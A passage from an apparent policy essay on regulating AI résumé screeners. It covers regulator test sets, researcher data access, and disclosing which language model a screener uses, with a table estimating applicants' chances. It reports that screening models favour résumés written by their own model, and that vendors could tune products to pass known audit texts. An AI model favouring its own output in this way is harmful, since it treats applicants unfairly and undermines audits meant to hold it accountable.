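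A regulator could go further and build its own test set by commissioning résumés that people write under observation and collecting blind human verdicts on them. It would then run the résumés through every vendor's product. This would prevent auditors from inventing convenient data and make products comparable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits in one public place, though they don't propose an official test set.

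The main difficulty is keeping the test texts secret. The vendor receives a copy each time the regulator submits them, and could adjust its product to do well on those texts alone. The 2,245 résumés in Xu and colleagues' experiment would be enough for eleven separate tests of 194 pairs, but they are already online, and vendors could have trained on them. The regulator would need fresh résumés regularly, and new model-written versions whenever a vendor changed its model. New York's department, which found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17, would need more money and expertise to do this.

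### Access for researchers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to share data with independent researchers. They cite as precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Their own study depended on the cooperation of the vendor, pymetrics. The contract gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the findings, but required the researchers to keep proprietary information confidential. The researchers worry that the unflattering results will discourage other vendors from cooperating, which is a good argument for a legal duty to share data.

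Giving researchers access has drawbacks that a duty to provide it would not remove. Applications contain personal information, and a work history can identify someone even with names deleted. Research is also slow. The pymetrics data ended in 2022 and the study appeared in 2026. In that time, a vendor using language models would probably have replaced its model several times.

Because pymetrics' models always gave the same result for the same input, the researchers could ask the vendor to run 939 past applicants through 495 models and see what would have happened if those people had applied more widely. This might not be possible with language models. A language model can score the same résumé differently each time, and once its developer retires it, nobody outside the company can run it. A useful duty would therefore require vendors to keep the original scores, prompts and model versions,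 and to repeat a sample of the evaluations while the model was still available.

### Naming the screening model

Xu and colleagues also suggest that employers disclose whether they screen résumés with AI and what safeguards they use. Gerchick and colleagues want published audits to identify the tool and its version. Neither proposal would necessarily reveal which language model the tool uses, and an outside auditor needs to know that to generate the screener's "own" text. If employers named the model, any researcher could test it directly, though without the vendor's prompt the results might not match the product's.

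Publishing the name would also tell applicants which chatbot to use. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose this raises the share who use the screener's model from 50% to 80%. The screener still favours those applicants by 60%, and there are still 40 places.

| | Half use the screener's model | 80% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place for those who use it | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Chance of a place for those who write unaided | 3.1% | 2.7% |
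| Unaided applicants who lose a place | about 5 | about 3 |

Fewer people lose a place in total because fewer write unaided, but those who still write unaided each have a worse chance than before. They may include people who cannot afford the better version of a chatbot or who think using one is dishonest. The people who switch gain less than they might hope, since most of their competitors have switched too. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the style of a dominant model becomes standard among applicants. Matching the employer's model could also backfire, as it would have with GPT-4o, which preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

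Employers could instead give the model's name to auditors, regulators and approved researchers in confidence, and publish it once the vendor had moved to another model. That would allow proper tests without helping applicants for the current vacancy exploit the model's preference for its own output. Secrecy would be imperfect, since some vendors already say whose models they use, as Talenteria did. Applicants would also have to rely on other people to check a system they knew little about. There would be little reason to keep the name secret if an independent auditor had confirmed that the vendor had almost eliminated the preference.
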